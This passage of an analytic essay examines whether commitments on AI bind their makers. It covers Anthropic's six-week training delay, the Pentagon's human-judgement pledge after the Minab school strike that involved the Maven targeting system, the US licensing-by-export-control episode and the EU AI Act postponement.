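How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can begin training in January with better methods.

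Lifland's figure measures how much time the world gains, while the test for constraint concerns what Anthropic lost, and a company can make a real sacrifice that achieves very little. But continuing the research also makes the sacrifice smaller, since the company loses less than six weeks of progress. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. Lifland's group expects this wait to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

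Anthropic could have had other motives for the delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, noted that the company had gone public on 19 November after raising a record $81 billion. A reputation for caution may be valuable to a company that sells to cautious businesses and has many new shareholders. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share offering. California had sued OpenAI two weeks before the announcement, which gave every developer a new reason to attend to its security.

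Anthropic announced the sacrifice itself, so the delay would be more convincing if there were separate evidence that the company was ready to train in November, such as computing capacity it had reserved and left idle. Internal records showing that some people argued for starting and lost would also help.

If the company's account is accurate, the delay is good evidence that its leaders will give something up for safety. It is weaker evidence of a norm, because Amodei may have been following his own judgement rather than an unwritten standard among developers that nobody should train a much stronger model before securing it. Other companies' behaviour would help us tell which. If the standard is shared, people will ask rivals that did not delay to explain why, and the rivals will feel that they need an answer.

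Kaplan had explained version 3.0 by saying that it made little sense for Anthropic to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", but nine months later the company slowed down alone. The six-week delay does not make his reason a pretext, because a pause of several years would be very different, and Karnofsky had allowed that a unilateral pause might sometimes be wise. But it suggests that Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as one to delay training for a limited time when its security was not ready. Anthropic chose to leave itself free to decide, so nobody could have accused it of a breach if it had started in November.

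In one respect, Anthropic's later conduct fits its explanation well. If a pause works only when everyone joins it, the company should want a law that binds everyone. Williams and Freund complained in March that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning required. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. This would apply something close to Anthropic's old promise to the whole industry. However, proposing a law demands much less of a company than obeying one, and Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

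Mowshowitz promised in the spring to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause is probably too short to settle that. January will be a better test, because Amodei said the pause would last "at least" six weeks. If the new safeguards are late and a competitor has just released a stronger model, waiting longer will cost Anthropic much more than the first six weeks did.

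## How do governments explain departures from their own commitments on AI?

Anthropic got out of its promise to pause by rewriting a policy. Governments can do the same, and they can also withhold the records that would show whether they followed their policies. This makes it hard to tell whether the United States is keeping its promise that people, not machines, decide whom to kill in war.

### The promise of human judgement

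The main written version of the promise is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current text (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security, a semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select its own. The department may build both kinds, although senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops get them. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous phrase "appropriate levels" from the directive's 2012 version.

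The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though it isn't legally binding. It is broader than the directive, and American officials described it as covering software that helps commanders make decisions, as well as weapons. Under the declaration, endorsing states should train the people who use such software to understand its limits and not to trust it too readily.

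American leaders have promised more in spoken statements than in either document. In April 2026 President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). CNN reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". According to CNN, the law holds commanders responsible for these decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI to make them.

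A commander who approves a list of targets after glancing at it has kept the spoken promise, but it is much less clear that they have exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

### What happened in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

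*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found American forces were probably responsible for the strike. The school is on a block that also contains buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security considers a lawful target. The main factual dispute in Just Security's legal analysis is the status of the school building itself.

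The American military chose many of its targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from different sources. Senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

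The extent of AI's contribution to the mistake is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. A source in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* said that Central Command, which runs the war, had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its record of the site.

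Later reports described a larger role for AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's unreleased review listed three contributing factors: reliance on Maven, the old intelligence, and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. In September, Outlook India reported Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

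These accounts could all be true. Maven could have passed on an old record as its designers intended, and an officer could then have approved the target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published evidence that would confirm this.

The allegation that most damages the American promise is that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts about it. Three sources told CNN this (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). If they are right, the software flagged the problem and human judgement was the safeguard that failed.

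### What officials said about it

The official replies below come from WRTV, Stewart and Ali, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, and a hearing covered by PBS News.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | President Trump | Blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings | Denial, later softened |
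| March | White House spokesperson | The investigation is ongoing, and the United States "does not target civilians" | Denial of intent |
| Late April | Hegseth | The Pentagon has an "ironclad commitment" to preventing civilian deaths and keeps humans in the loop | Denial |
| May | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | The inquiry is complex because the school was on an active missile base | Reason for delay |
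| 24 June | President Trump | "I don't think it was us" | Denial |
| 13 July | Pentagon official | The investigation is ongoing, with no updates to announce | Close to silence |

Lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams. The White House spokesperson answered neither question and instead denied that the United States aims at civilians.

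Trump's denial in June contradicted the military's own initial finding. According to AP (2026), he also said he had not read the Pentagon's report and that people might never establish who was at fault. In Morse and Pratt's experiments, a credible rebuttal cancelled the effect of a denial. The Pentagon has the evidence that could settle who fired the missile, so a denial is easier to maintain while that evidence stays secret.

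Pentagon officials would have had a better excuse if they had made an applicability challenge, saying that the directive did not cover Maven at all. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven is arguably just software for analysing intelligence. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon needs updating to include software that selects targets, which suggests that the present definition doesn't clearly include it.

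In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than its text supports. The official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that people remain responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. Google had made a similar concession over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The official's statement is good evidence that the Pentagon thinks its audience expects a human to make the decision, whatever the directive requires.

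It is also awkward for the Pentagon, because if humans make every lethal decision, then a human made this one, and the Pentagon can be asked what that person knew and had time to check.

### Nine months without a report

Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. On 19 May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", while a lawmaker complained of "endless stalling", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week. The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

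Some of this delay may be justified, because the United States was still fighting Iran and a full report could reveal how it finds targets. But the senators had asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent it from happening again. The Pentagon could probably say whether a person checked the target and how recent the intelligence was without revealing much to Iran. As with covert action, secrecy suggests that officials expect objections, but here we can't distinguish that motive from ordinary military caution or fear of legal liability. The UN mission that investigated the strike cited grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes.

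### Did the promise restrain the military?

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds or less, though this isn't the time spent on each target, since many people work at once and planners can prepare targets months ahead. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to review the intelligence, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

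The most useful missing information is how many of Maven's recommendations people rejected, and why. If officers regularly removed sites because the evidence was old, their judgement was making a difference. If they removed almost none, either the recommendations were excellent or the approval was a formality, and we would need to check a sample of approved targets to find out which. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that he thinks the biggest risk is that nobody assesses the results afterwards, whoever made the decision.

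The Pentagon does badly on the test of whether insiders can block a plan. Soon after taking office, Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to help prevent accidental attacks on civilians, NPR reported. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand put the cut at 90%. Hegseth replied that the military had "every resource necessary". Shortly after the war began, he had also criticised "stupid rules of engagement", which is a validity challenge to limits on force. So he endorsed human judgement over AI while weakening some of the checks that help people use that judgement well.

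The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is harder to interpret. In January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon retaliated, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the Pentagon intends a human to make every lethal decision, a contract that rules out fully autonomous weapons would seem to restrict it little.

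The Pentagon's defence is that elected leaders and commanders, not suppliers, should decide how the military fights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes this a general policy by requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An official could sincerely hold this principle and still firmly believe in human judgement. But the dispute shows that the Pentagon preferred to keep the option of autonomous weapons, so we can't treat its promise as a decision to give them up.

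In the same memorandum, the US government criticises competitors for using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A government that applies this standard to rivals should be able to describe the oversight behind its own strikes, but so far it has withheld the findings on Minab.

The promise may still have had an effect. Commanders may have rejected targets or kept people in the process when machines would have been faster, and outsiders would see little sign of this in a secret war. But they may also have kept people involved because they didn't trust the software, in which case they gave up nothing for the norm. The public evidence that a norm exists is much stronger than the evidence that it constrains behavior.

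### Changing the rule after the strike

Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, more than three months after the strike. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It cites the rapid progress of AI and the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations as reasons, and doesn't mention Minab.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, concerned that a hurried revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement.

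There are good reasons to update the January 2023 directive, including doubt about whether it covers software like Maven. An update that covered such software and required a minimum check of old intelligence would make the promise more demanding and also count as repair. If it instead made approval faster and left "appropriate" undefined, the Pentagon would have less to explain after the next mistake.

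### An agreement with no published text

The directive is vague, but critics can quote it. After Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, their governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

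Being involved in a decision requires much less than controlling it, so the strike on the school in Minab would satisfy Bessent's description if an officer approved the school from a list. China could also say it never agreed to his wording. Neither government has yet needed an excuse, because nobody can show what would count as a breach.

Outsiders can't apply the tests to spoken agreements. These agreements can still matter, since diplomats may know more than they publish and each side can remind the other of what its leader said. Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covered far fewer decisions, but the White House published it, which gave critics a standard to cite.

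### A voluntary system and a forced withdrawal

The American government's promises to AI companies raise a similar problem. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. A one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) attributes part of the concern to AI's ability to find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human help. The order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

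Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

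The government could reasonably argue that the withdrawal broke no promise because its commitment did not apply. The order stated that it did not itself create a licensing requirement, and export controls rest on separate, much older laws. The voluntary framework had also barely begun, so officials could say that they needed another tool for an urgent case.

That defence is correct about the wording, but an assurance that a company needs no licence means little if the government can remove its product from the market anyway. Other developers also learned that the government might back a request with an order, so their cooperation since June is poor evidence that the framework is voluntary.

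In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing a direct request to release information about the framework. The government may want to hide which dangerous abilities it tests for, but it could still publish who has to submit a model, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Without those rules, we can't tell whether officials would treat a rival's model as they treated Anthropic's, or whether their reason for intervening has any limit.

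A promise not to require licences constrains the government only if companies can sometimes refuse officials' requests. The best evidence of this would be a case in which officials asked a developer to delay a model, the developer refused, and the government allowed the release although it had the legal power to stop it.

### Postponing duties before they apply

The European Union has explained itself far more openly. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, and many of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be "no pause". On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the duties.

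The Commission's main reason for seeking a delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. In giving this reason, it accepted the rules and asked for more time, much as Google did when it said a safety report was on its way. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on business and help European companies compete. Those aims are closer to a validity challenge, because they would be reasons to loosen the rules even if the standards had been ready.

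The delay was not a breach, since the Commission asked legislators to change the law before the duties applied. It also had to persuade the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which could have refused. Anthropic's critics had no such power over version 3.0, and the American public has none over an unpublished framework. But Parliament and the governments faced the same pressure from business as the Commission, so their agreement doesn't show that its reason for the delay was good.

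The original proposal tied the delay fairly closely to the reason given for it. The duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the governments provisionally agreed to fix those two dates as the start dates instead. Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies can now wait until then even if the standards are finished early.

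The reason for the delay will be easier to judge as the new dates approach. If the standards are ready and the Commission still asks for more time, late standards were probably not the main reason for the first postponement.
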